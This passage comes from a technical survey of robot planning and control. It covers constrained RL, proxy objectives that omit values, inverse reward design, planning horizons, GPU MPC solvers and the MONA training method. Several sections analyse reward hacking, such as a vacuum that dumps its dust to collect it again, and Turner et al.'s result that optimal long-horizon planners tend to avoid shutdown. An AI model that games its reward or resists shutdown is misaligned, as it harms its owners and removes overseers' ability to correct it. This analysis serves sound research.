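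Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by letting the weights change while the robot operates. Each weight, or multiplier, rises when the robot has fallen short of a requirement and falls when the robot has exceeded it, so its value reflects past shortfalls. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one, and that the average reward differs from the best possible by at most a fixed multiple of the adjustment step. For policies A and B, the weight would hover around 30 and the robot would keep switching between the two, spending equal time on each in the long run. Many algorithms that train robot policies under limits adjust the multipliers in much the same way during training, but stopping at some point and keeping the latest policy does not guarantee these results.

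Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first. Training a robot seldom produces the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish good compromises from bad ones. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking from several objectives only if that ranking matches the order given by a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. Maximising one quantity under a limit on another doesn't produce such a ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

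The two-policy example shows why. Let $p$ be the share of runs on which the robot follows A. The designer ranks the robot's behaviour higher as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, then lower once the risk passes the limit. The expected value of any single reward is a straight-line function of $p$, so it can't rise and then fall.

The three results are consistent. At $\lambda=30$ the weighted problem has the right optimal value, as the duality theorem requires. The right policy is among its optima, but it is tied with wrong ones, and the remaining policies are ranked incorrectly. Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that makes no random choices and has no memory, some reward makes it the only optimal policy. However, a designer may need to know the policy already to write that reward down.

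The constrained problem and its dual can even have different optimal values when the robot's model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the designer plans for the worst case. The duality gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single point. The occupation-measure argument no longer applies because each policy has a different measure for each possible model.

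Skalse and Abate also study instructions about what a robot could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one known environment, some reward expresses the instruction, but no single reward expresses it in all environments unless the instruction is trivial. The cart's terminal condition, $v^2\le 2bd$, is this type of instruction because it requires that the cart still be able to stop. A penalty on states that break the condition for $b=1$ would be wrong for a cart with worn brakes. A planner with a dynamics model can recalculate the condition when $b$ changes, which a fixed reward can't do.

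### Objectives that leave something out

In the cases so far, the designer knew what to protect but had trouble expressing it. Often, though, the objective omits something the designer would care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such omissions to the gaps in contracts between people, which never cover every eventuality, and argues that they are fundamental and not only the result of poor engineering.

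In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which leaving something a person values out of a robot's objective is certain to harm that person. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, each of which raises the person's utility $U$ as it increases. A resource constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute, prevents the attributes from all growing without limit. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The robot receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and it keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

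A small example satisfies their conditions. Let $x$ stand for deliveries and $y$ for the comfort of the people in the building, both measured from the best balance between them. The robot's time and floor space impose $x+y\le 0$, and the utility is

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}.$$

The proxy objective is $x$ alone. The robot starts at $x=-1$, where people are very comfortable and parcels arrive late. Each day it shifts one unit of resources to deliveries.

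| Day | Deliveries $x$ | Comfort $y$ | True utility $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 | −54.6 |

The proxy improves every day, but the true utility rises on the first day, returns to its starting level on the second, and then collapses. A weaker robot that could find no way to raise the proxy after the first day would have left its owner better off. A one-day test would not have revealed the problem.

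The main theorem needs two conditions. The first is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are typically enough to satisfy this condition, if the utility added by each further unit of resources spent on an attribute falls towards zero. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If comfort in the example could never drop below −1, the true utility could never drop below its starting value.

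Under these conditions, a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit ends up with utility at or below $u$, for any level $u$, however low.

1. Among the possible states worth at least $u$, find the one with the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. From that state, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy mentions.
3. The proxy is now higher than in any state worth at least $u$.
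4. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass this value, and from then on its state must be worth less than $u$.

The argument doesn't depend on how the robot optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the first condition fails, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit while the true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

A warehouse cart can't increase its proxy indefinitely, and the damage it can do is limited, so the theorem is more worrying for systems with large resources and long operating times. The theorem also suggests that hard constraints help by raising the lowest value an attribute can reach. If every attribute the owner values were constrained in this way, the second condition would not hold, but designers can constrain only the attributes they think of.

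Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some remedies work within their model. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy then increases true utility, though the possible increase may be small. In the delivery example, freezing comfort at its starting value leaves no resources for extra deliveries. Keeping many attributes constant is also hard when nobody has listed them.

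Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly, but this alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the first update. Switching the robot off at once then gives the best guarantee. But if the robot wastes no resources and the proxy always consists of the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, true utility rises between updates. In the example, the designer would ask for more deliveries at $x=-1$ and stop the robot at $x=0$, where both attributes matter equally. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up and must not interfere with the updates.

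Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each update, the designer names the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. If utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, this process converges to the best possible state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limits on optimisation power. Such limits would correspond to stopping on day 1.

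### The written objective as evidence

Updating the proxy requires somebody to notice the problem in time. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot itself should allow for omissions in its reward function. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, then tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't cover. If it takes the function literally, it may drive straight in.

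The proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells, with weights $w$. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, and $\tilde\phi$ denotes the average features of the paths that these weights produce on her training maps. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour on those maps. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that her true weights are $w$:

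$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees the reward function, and $\beta$ measures Alice's competence as a designer. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all the reward functions she could have written, which prevents the formula from favouring weights that would make any behaviour look good.

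The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward function Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$ in the formula. The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass, but its probability distribution over the lava weight stays the same as it was at the start.

This uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it. Suppose the robot can take 5 steps to the target through two cells of lava, or 9 steps around them, and each step costs 1. The lava weight is −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. On average the lava is harmless, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route at a cost of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case,

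$$\max_{\text{path}}\ \min_{w\in\text{sample}}\ w^\top\phi(\text{path}),$$

where the sample consists of weights drawn from the distribution above. The short route could now cost 25, so the robot goes round.

They tested the method in simulation on grid maps and counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but Alice's reward function didn't use it meaningfully. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings on the training maps but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions.

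In two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements per cell. When Alice's reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. When it came from a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, all methods did much worse, because the classifier often labelled some lava cell as the target. The robot then reasoned from labels that did not distinguish that lava from the target.

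The method has other limits, most of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a pot of gold. Calculating the probabilities requires solving many planning problems, and the method works only if the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features. Their model of Alice's mistakes is very simple, and they proposed studies with people to check it.

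A wrong model of the designer can make matters worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are mistaken about which options a person considered. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she compared all the packets concludes that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

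In a simulation of this problem, a person demonstrates routes on a grid with lava. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, and all of these cross some lava. The robot wrongly assumes that the person also considered, and rejected, a route that avoids lava but never reaches the goal. It therefore underestimates how much the person dislikes lava. The robot's next route scores 0.67 lower than it would have with the correct assumption, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2.

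In random trials with other kinds of mistake, the typical loss was zero, since the robot usually chose the same route anyway. Some mistakes cancel out on average, because swapping the assumed and actual options turns each loss into an equal gain. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly thought the person had considered the best option. In the extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

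Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but they name written rewards as another case in which the robot has to guess which options the person considered. Inverse reward design can therefore go wrong if the robot guesses incorrectly. If one training map had contained a patch of lava that Alice overlooked, the robot would treat her leaving lava out of the reward as a deliberate choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences will be entirely correct, so inference methods need to tolerate some error, and the important question is how much they can. They also stress that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, which a better model of the person would not change.

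### Distant harm and long horizons

The horizon determines how much of a plan's harm the optimiser counts. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, harm 100 steps away, which is 10 seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second, counts for $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 per cent, of its size. A robot that can gain 1 unit now will accept any harm below about 169 units at that distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would reject the plan if the harm exceeded about 2.7 units. In MPC with a fixed horizon, the optimiser ignores harm beyond the end of the plan unless a terminal condition accounts for it.

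Discounting weakens the limits in a CMDP too. Suppose the limit on discounted expected collisions is 0.1. A collision certain to happen 45 steps after the start counts as $0.95^{45}$, which is just under 0.1, so a policy that always crashes then satisfies the limit. Averaging over an endless run, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, doesn't help here, because a single collision averages out to zero. A safe set avoids both problems because it requires the constraints to hold at every future moment, however distant.

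A longer horizon lets a robot foresee distant harm, but it also gives a robot with a wrong objective more ways to achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the dust it collects, so it ejects its dust and collects it again. Suppose it collects 1 unit a second from a nearly clean floor. Emptying the bin onto the floor takes 10 seconds, after which it collects 2 units a second. Over a horizon of $T$ seconds, ordinary cleaning earns $T$ and emptying the bin earns $2(T-10)$, which is greater only when $T$ exceeds 20. A designer who tested the machine with a 15-second horizon would see it clean properly. If the designer later extended the horizon to 30 seconds, the machine would empty its bin onto the floor. Some researchers therefore train systems to be short-sighted.

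Whether the objective is harmful depends on the horizon, so the advice from the stability proofs to extend the horizon makes sense only if the objective is still worth pursuing over a longer one.

Some researchers expect long-sighted optimisers in general to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies for most reward functions do this in certain environments, and their paper calls it seeking power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites their work on the potential of advanced AI systems to accumulate power.

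To see the main idea, suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it is switched off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a hall with three rooms and can choose one to stay in. If any four different rewards are assigned to the three rooms and the off state in every possible order, the highest reward is in a room in three quarters of the orders, so a robot whose objective depends almost entirely on where it ends up goes right in those cases. A robot whose objective depends only on the next step compares the off state with the hall, so the number of rooms beyond the hall doesn't affect its choice.

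The general theorem uses a similar counting argument and holds only under restrictive conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the robot must observe them fully and follow an exactly optimal policy. The options on one side must include a copy of the options on the other, so that swapping the rewards between matching states turns a reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger. Conclusions about where the robot ends up also require a discount factor close to 1. "Most" means at least half of the ways of rearranging a reward function's values among the states.

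The main criticism is of the theorem's assumption that rewards are assigned to states at random. Designers choose rewards deliberately, and a designer who wants the robot to accept being switched off can give that state a high reward. Training doesn't pick a reward function at random either, and it doesn't find the exact optimum, which the hardness results show is infeasible for most robots. The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular trained robot will resist its off switch, but it does show that accepting shutdown isn't the default for an optimal long-horizon planner in the environments it covers. The designer has to provide for shutdown in the objective or the constraints.

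## What experiments show about horizon length, model error and solver speed

The earlier arguments for a long horizon depend on an accurate model and a solver that finishes in time. When a robot estimates its model from data, planning further ahead accounts for more consequences but relies on predictions that get worse with every step. Most experiments on this trade-off are simulations, and some also show what a faster solver can and can't improve.

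### Short horizons and scarce data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a robot with an estimated model can earn more reward by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its designer cares about. They studied Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The designer judges a policy by its total reward at a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner may use a smaller factor $\gamma$. The horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ gives a horizon of about 100 steps and $\gamma=0.9$ gives about 10.

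A planner that searches for the best policy in an estimated model can overfit, in the statistical sense. A very flexible curve can pass through every noisy data point and still predict new points badly, because it has fitted the noise. Similarly, the more policies a planner can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them scores well only because of chance errors in the data.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, for fixed rewards, the discount factor $\gamma$ controls how many policies can be optimal. They count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At $\gamma=0$ only the next reward matters, so only one policy qualifies, barring ties. Raising $\gamma$ can add policies to this set but never removes any. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, the set for $\gamma$ close to 1 contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible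 policies, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, the count goes from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

A simple construction shows why the set never loses a member. If a policy is optimal for some world at $\gamma=0.9$, it is also optimal at $\gamma=0.99$ in a slower version of that world, where the robot stays where it is on about 91 per cent of steps and otherwise moves as before. Every policy's total reward in the slower world at $\gamma=0.99$ is exactly ten times its total in the original world at $\gamma=0.9$, so the policies rank the same in both.

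The count then enters a bound on the planning loss, which is the most that the planner's policy can fall short of the best policy from any starting state. If the data contain $n$ observations of every action in every state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}\;+\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

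Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the number of steps by which the planner's horizon falls short of the designer's, so it is zero when the two horizons are equal. The second term is the loss from model error. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planner's horizon and shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data.

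The horizon that minimises the bound grows with the amount of data. Suppose a problem has 10 states and 2 actions, the designer's horizon is 100 steps, the confidence level is 95 per cent, and all 1,024 policies are counted at every $\gamma$. With $n=1{,}000$ observations of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 3 steps. With $n=100{,}000$, it is lowest at about 30 steps, and only at around $n=1.1$ million is it lowest at the full 100. Nobody would need that much data for such a small problem, so the formula explains the trade-off but isn't a practical way to choose a horizon.

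Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and five possible next states for each action. They used datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, which gave an average of 2.5 observations of each action in each state for the smallest dataset and 25 for the largest. For each dataset, they estimated a model, computed its optimal policy at 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each policy did in the true problem with a discount factor of 0.99.

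The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly every problem. But the average best factor stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of only two or three steps. Even with 50 runs, planning with the designer's factor of 0.99 increased the loss.

Random problems of this kind probably exaggerate the benefit of a short horizon. Each action can lead to half of all the states, so the robot could be almost anywhere after a few steps, whatever it did first. Distant rewards therefore depend little on the present choice. The present choice matters more for a cart approaching a wall, because braking too late makes a collision certain. The experiment also measured average reward and had no hard constraints, so it does not justify a horizon shorter than the braking time in a planner without a terminal condition.

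Limited computing time can have the same effect as limited data. In RockSample, a simulated problem, the planner had an accurate model but too many states to solve exactly, so it estimated each action's value from a sample of simulated futures. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward at every sample size, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

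A designer can also use the data to choose the horizon. Jiang and colleagues split each dataset into three parts, estimated a model from two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model estimated from the remaining part. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the discount factor with the best average score. They found losses close to those of the best fixed factor at every data size, but warn that the scores are biased when data are scarce.

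### Planning with learned models

Recent planners often use a world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions. The network usually works with a compressed description of the scene, called a latent state, and predicts several steps ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Errors can therefore build up as they do in the forecasts discussed earlier.

*HaM-World* (2026) describes such a model and tests how its planning horizon affects performance. The planner uses the cross-entropy method. At each control step, it draws 128 candidate sequences of six actions and scores each by the predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of the final state's value, which serves as a terminal cost. It then shifts its sampling towards the best 16. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action.

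In the horizon test, the researchers kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the number of planning steps. The return is the total reward in an episode, and the last column gives computing time relative to the six-step planner.

| Simulated task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon found | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps | Computing time at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole up on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 4.6 times |
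| Make a two-legged cheetah run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | 3.3 times |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | 3.2 times |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | 3.3 times |

Lengthening the planning horizon from six steps to twelve or slightly more improved the return by 6 to 8 per cent on two tasks, but six steps was already best on the other two. With a 20-step horizon, the return on the finger task fell by 86 per cent. The model's prediction error on that task, measured as a squared distance in the latent state, rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 2.53 after 7 and 11.55 after 20.

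Prediction error may not fully explain the decline. The arm's error at 20 steps was even higher, at 14.05, yet its return fell by only 16 per cent. The planner also had the same number of candidates at every horizon, even though a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions as a six-step plan. Some of the decline could therefore come from a weaker search, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The researchers tested their own planner, in simulation only, with three training runs per task.

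The choice of model can depend on the horizon too. *HaM-World* had lower error than TD-MPC2, an established alternative, on all four tasks at 3 and 5 steps, but higher error on all four at 20. On the finger task, TD-MPC2's error was much larger than *HaM-World*'s after 3 steps, at 3.48, but rose only to 3.90 after 20. The researchers didn't vary the model's planning horizon, so it remains unclear whether TD-MPC2 could make use of longer plans.

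Within a short horizon, better prediction led to better choices. If every candidate's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the highest-scoring candidate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. In a test, both models scored the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. The new model ranked the truly best plan first in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for TD-MPC2. The new planner also took about three times as long per step, at 25 milliseconds against 8.

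An independent reproduction found that, for distant goals, better prediction does not always lead to better planning. LeWorldModel (2026) is a world model that learns from images. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt it for its simplest test, in which a point moves between two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three sets of trained weights: his own early version, the version the original researchers released, and his own later version, which had several corrections to how it processed images and actions.

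Singh kept the planner the same and varied the goal and the number of steps allowed. Near goals were positions 25 frames ahead in recorded runs, and far goals were 100 frames ahead. Prediction error is measured relative to the error of a forecast that nothing moves, so a value below 1 means the prediction was more accurate than that forecast.

| Model | One-step prediction error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
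|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models succeeded more often at reaching near goals, but the least accurate model, an early version, was by far the best at reaching far ones. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models tended to overshoot far goals and ended on average 117 and 123 units away, further than random actions did (111 units). Tripling the number of steps raised the early version's success rate by 26 percentage points but did little for the others.

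Singh suggests that a more accurate model may give the planner sharper differences between plans' scores, so it picks near-maximal actions, whereas flatter scores from a less accurate model may lead to gentler ones. The objective scores only the final distance, so it doesn't penalise near-maximal actions until the end of the plan. If this explanation, which Singh did not test, is correct, the overshoot comes partly from that objective, and adding a cost on effort or on distance along the way might reduce it.

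The evidence is also thin, since it comes from only three models, each from a single training run, with 50 episodes per test. The early version took one image frame as input and the others took three, so the number of frames could explain the result as well as prediction accuracy. All the far goals came from recorded runs in which the original data-collection policy ran out of time, so they may be unusually hard.

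Another of Singh's experiments shows how misleading a result from one model can be. In a planned comparison of 110 matched pairs of goals, an early version of his model reached 79 per cent of goals in the same room and 40 per cent of those in the other room, a difference with a very small p-value. Correcting the scale of the actions reduced the gap to 13 percentage points. With the corrected model, the sign reversed and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The far-goal result needs a similar test with more models, but it already shows that one-step accuracy alone is a risky way to choose a model for long-range planning.

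### What faster solvers buy

A robot can usefully plan only as far ahead as its model error and computing time allow. Several groups have recently moved MPC onto graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The standard method for using the time structure of a plan works through the steps in order, so it benefits little from GPUs.

*CUDAMPC* (Akbari and Greeff, 2026) splits the horizon into short segments and assigns each to a different part of the GPU. Each part solves for its own steps and exchanges values only with its neighbours, repeating until the solutions match where the segments meet. The underlying algorithm is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which enforces hard constraints by moving each step's variables to the nearest point that satisfies them.

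Much of the speed comes from avoiding overhead. For a 1,000-step plan on a model of an unstable aircraft, an implementation of the same algorithm in a general-purpose machine-learning library started 172,456 GPU programs per solve. Akbari and Greeff replaced them with one program that keeps its data in fast on-chip memory. This cut the average time per iteration from 0.86 to 0.006 milliseconds, so the 2,000 iterations take about 12 milliseconds instead of about 1.7 seconds and fit within the 50-millisecond control period.

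They then compared solvers on six simulated robots. For each solver they used the longest horizon it could handle within the control period, and they measured how far the robot strayed from its reference. The errors are root-mean-square values in each robot's own units, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Problem | Control period | Best CPU result: horizon, error | CUDAMPC: horizon, error |
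|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 ms | 1 s, 0.860 | 10 s, 0.986 |
| Cart with pole | 10 ms | 5 s, 3.364 | 10 s, 3.693 |
| Parking a car among obstacles | 100 ms | 6 s, 4.742 (stuck in a poor plan) | 100 s, 3.766 |
| Reversing a truck with a trailer | 100 ms | 100 s, 5.498 | 100 s, 6.418 |
| Drone balancing a pole | 10 ms | 0.6 s, unstable | 6 s, 0.466 |
| Ten robots avoiding each other | 100 ms | none fast enough | 10 s, 4.685 |

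The longer horizon didn't help on the simpler problems. The pendulum's error was about 15 per cent higher with ten times the horizon. Both solvers planned 100 seconds ahead for the truck, so horizon can't explain the difference there. Akbari and Greeff think the CPU solvers' better convergence outweighed the longer horizon on these problems. In CUDAMPC, each step exchanges values only with its neighbours, so information from the end of a 1,000-step plan needs roughly 1,000 iterations to affect the first input. Starting from the previous plan reduces this problem but may not remove it.

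The larger problems show clearer gains. A 100-second plan let the car find its way around obstacles without a separate route planner, and the drone stayed upright. At a shorter, 10-second horizon, CUDAMPC took 5.75 milliseconds on the parking problem, while acados, a widely used CPU solver, took 166 milliseconds. However, the table compares different solvers at different horizons. Running CUDAMPC at several horizons would show how much of the gain comes from the longer plan.

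With ten robots, the outcome depended on how each solver handled collisions. CUDAMPC made collision avoidance a hard constraint, and the robots got through without colliding. Another GPU solver planned over the same 10 seconds and was slightly faster, taking 26 milliseconds to CUDAMPC's 28, but it made collision avoidance a soft constraint. With low penalties the robots collided, and with penalties high enough to prevent this they blocked each other and stopped. A faster solver would not have fixed this problem, which comes from the choice of penalty weight discussed in the previous section.

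Akbari and Greeff also timed GPU-SLS, Fang and Chou's solver, which optimises safety margins and a feedback rule together with the path. With a 100-step plan, it needed about 0.4 seconds for the truck, four times the control period, and about 0.3 seconds for the drone with the pole, 30 times the control period. It ran out of memory on longer plans. Fang and Chou, however, describe their method as running in milliseconds. The slower times come from a competitor's test on a laptop with 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. GPU-SLS is also built for a harder task than CUDAMPC, which doesn't plan for disturbances.

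Another GPU solver, *FAME-QP* (Rajkumar, Goswami and Stockar, 2026), speeds up the dense formulation, in which the inputs are the only unknowns. It inverts the main matrix in advance, so each iteration only has to multiply a vector by a stored matrix. For a drone with four inputs and a 100-step plan, the stored matrix has 160,000 entries if the only limits are on the inputs. Its size quadruples when the horizon doubles, and the solver has to update the inverse if the model changes.

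Rajkumar and colleagues tested their solver on a simulated humanoid and quadrotor. It ran faster than the competing GPU solvers but controlled the robots only about as well. The time saved could be used for a longer planning horizon, a more detailed model or other programs on the same GPU.

Both teams tested their own solvers and got their robot results in simulation. CPU solvers are already fast enough for some demanding machines. Akbari and Greeff cite an aggressive quadrotor controller that runs acados at up to 190 updates a second on a small onboard computer. The case for GPUs is strongest when a robot needs a long plan with many interacting constraints.

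### What hardware adds

Experiments on real robots show that a controller can work well with a short planning horizon and a rough model. *Dynamic Locomotion in the MIT Cheetah 3 Through Convex Model-Predictive Control* (Di Carlo, Wensing and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known example. Its controller treated the four-legged robot as a single rigid body with massless legs and took footstep timing as given. With further simplifications, choosing the ground forces became a convex quadratic program.

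The controller planned up to half a second ahead and updated its plan 20 to 30 times a second, solving each optimisation problem in under a millisecond. The robot trotted, bounded and galloped with the same objective weights, and reached 3 m/s. Solving took only a few per cent of the 33 to 50 milliseconds between updates, so solver speed was probably not the main limit on the horizon. A longer plan would have relied more on a simplified model and on a fixed footstep schedule that a push might disrupt.

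Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared optimal control and RL more directly in drone racing. In *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing*, they found that a policy trained with RL outperformed optimal-control methods. On a real drone, the policy reached 108 km/h and accelerations above 12 times that of gravity.

The researchers concluded that RL had won because it optimised a better objective. The optimal-control methods first planned a path and then tried to follow it. The fastest path for the model uses almost all the available thrust, which leaves little for corrections. If the real drone drifts off the path, a controller that penalises distance from the path will try to bring it back, even when a new line to the next gate would be faster. The learned policy had no path to follow and was rewarded for progress through the gates. Training in simulation with varied physics also taught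 it to cope with errors in the model.

This conclusion implies that MPC should catch up if its objective reflects the race itself. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*. A neural network sets the weights of a short-horizon MPC problem, and RL trains the network on the racing reward. MPC optimises over the next moments, while a learned value function accounts for later consequences during training. In real flights at up to 21 m/s, the combined controller matched the best pure RL policies. In tests, it also performed better in unfamiliar situations and when the drone's dynamics changed.

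The result agrees with the 2023 conclusion, although the two teams share members and come from the same laboratory. The successful controller uses both MPC and RL, which weakens the case for treating them simply as competing methods.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with a classical feedback controller, which has no planning horizon, at making a quadrotor's arm follow a path. Earlier comparisons had often given RL better access to the task's objective, to data for tuning, or to the path ahead. When both methods had the same information, the gap between them was much smaller. RL was better at fast manoeuvres, and the classical controller settled with less error. The task differs from racing, but the study supports the view that a controller's objective and information can matter more than its type.

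### Optimisation as a teacher

Long plans are more practical when the robot doesn't have to wait for the optimiser to compute them. A designer can run the optimiser during training to produce examples for a neural network, which then controls the robot. This differs from the systems in the first section, where a learned planner directs an MPC controller.

The procedure usually has four stages.

1. An optimiser computes motions that satisfy the equations of motion and the limits on joints, torques and contacts.
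2. A simulator runs the policy, and the policy earns reward for staying close to those motions. A typical reward is $\exp(-\|x-x_{\text{ref}}\|^2/\sigma^2)$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned state and $\sigma$ sets how much deviation the designer tolerates.
3. The simulator varies friction, masses and pushes, so the policy learns corrections that the original plan didn't contain.
4. The finished policy runs on the robot and computes each action in a single pass through the network.

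In *Opt2Skill*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this approach for the humanoid robot Digit. They computed whole-body motions for walking and handling objects with an optimiser, then used RL to train policies to follow them. These policies tracked motions better and succeeded more often than policies trained on human demonstrations or on motions that matched only the robot's geometry. Including the planned torques also improved control of contact forces in tasks such as wiping a table. The policies also worked on the real robot.

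The optimiser in *Opt2Skill* works offline, so strictly speaking it is trajectory optimisation, not MPC. A planner can also replan repeatedly during training, as in *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2024), where a model-based planner chooses footholds for a quadruped and a learned policy tries to hit them. Pure RL has trouble on stepping stones because random exploration rarely finds a valid foothold, whereas the planner supplies one from the start. *DTC* still runs the planner on the real robot, so some of the computation remains during operation.

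Learning from an optimiser moves most of the computation to training, when delays don't matter, but it replaces the optimiser's hard constraints with a reward for imitating its solutions, so the policy may break a joint or force limit that every example respected. The policy is also rewarded for following a path, which is the objective that Song and colleagues criticised. A designer can reduce this problem by also rewarding task performance and tolerating larger deviations from the path, though the policy then has more freedom to exploit errors in the task reward.

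### Shortening the horizon to limit exploitation

In the cases so far, designers shortened the horizon because the model was inaccurate or time was limited. A wrong objective is another reason to shorten it. The vacuum cleaner in the previous section emptied its bin onto the floor only when its horizon was long enough for it to benefit from doing so. In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a training method.

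Ordinary RL trains an action on all the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce an early step whose only purpose is to make a later exploit possible. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. In simplified form, the two methods maximise

$$\text{ordinary RL: }\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big],\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\ \mathbb E\big[r_t+q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

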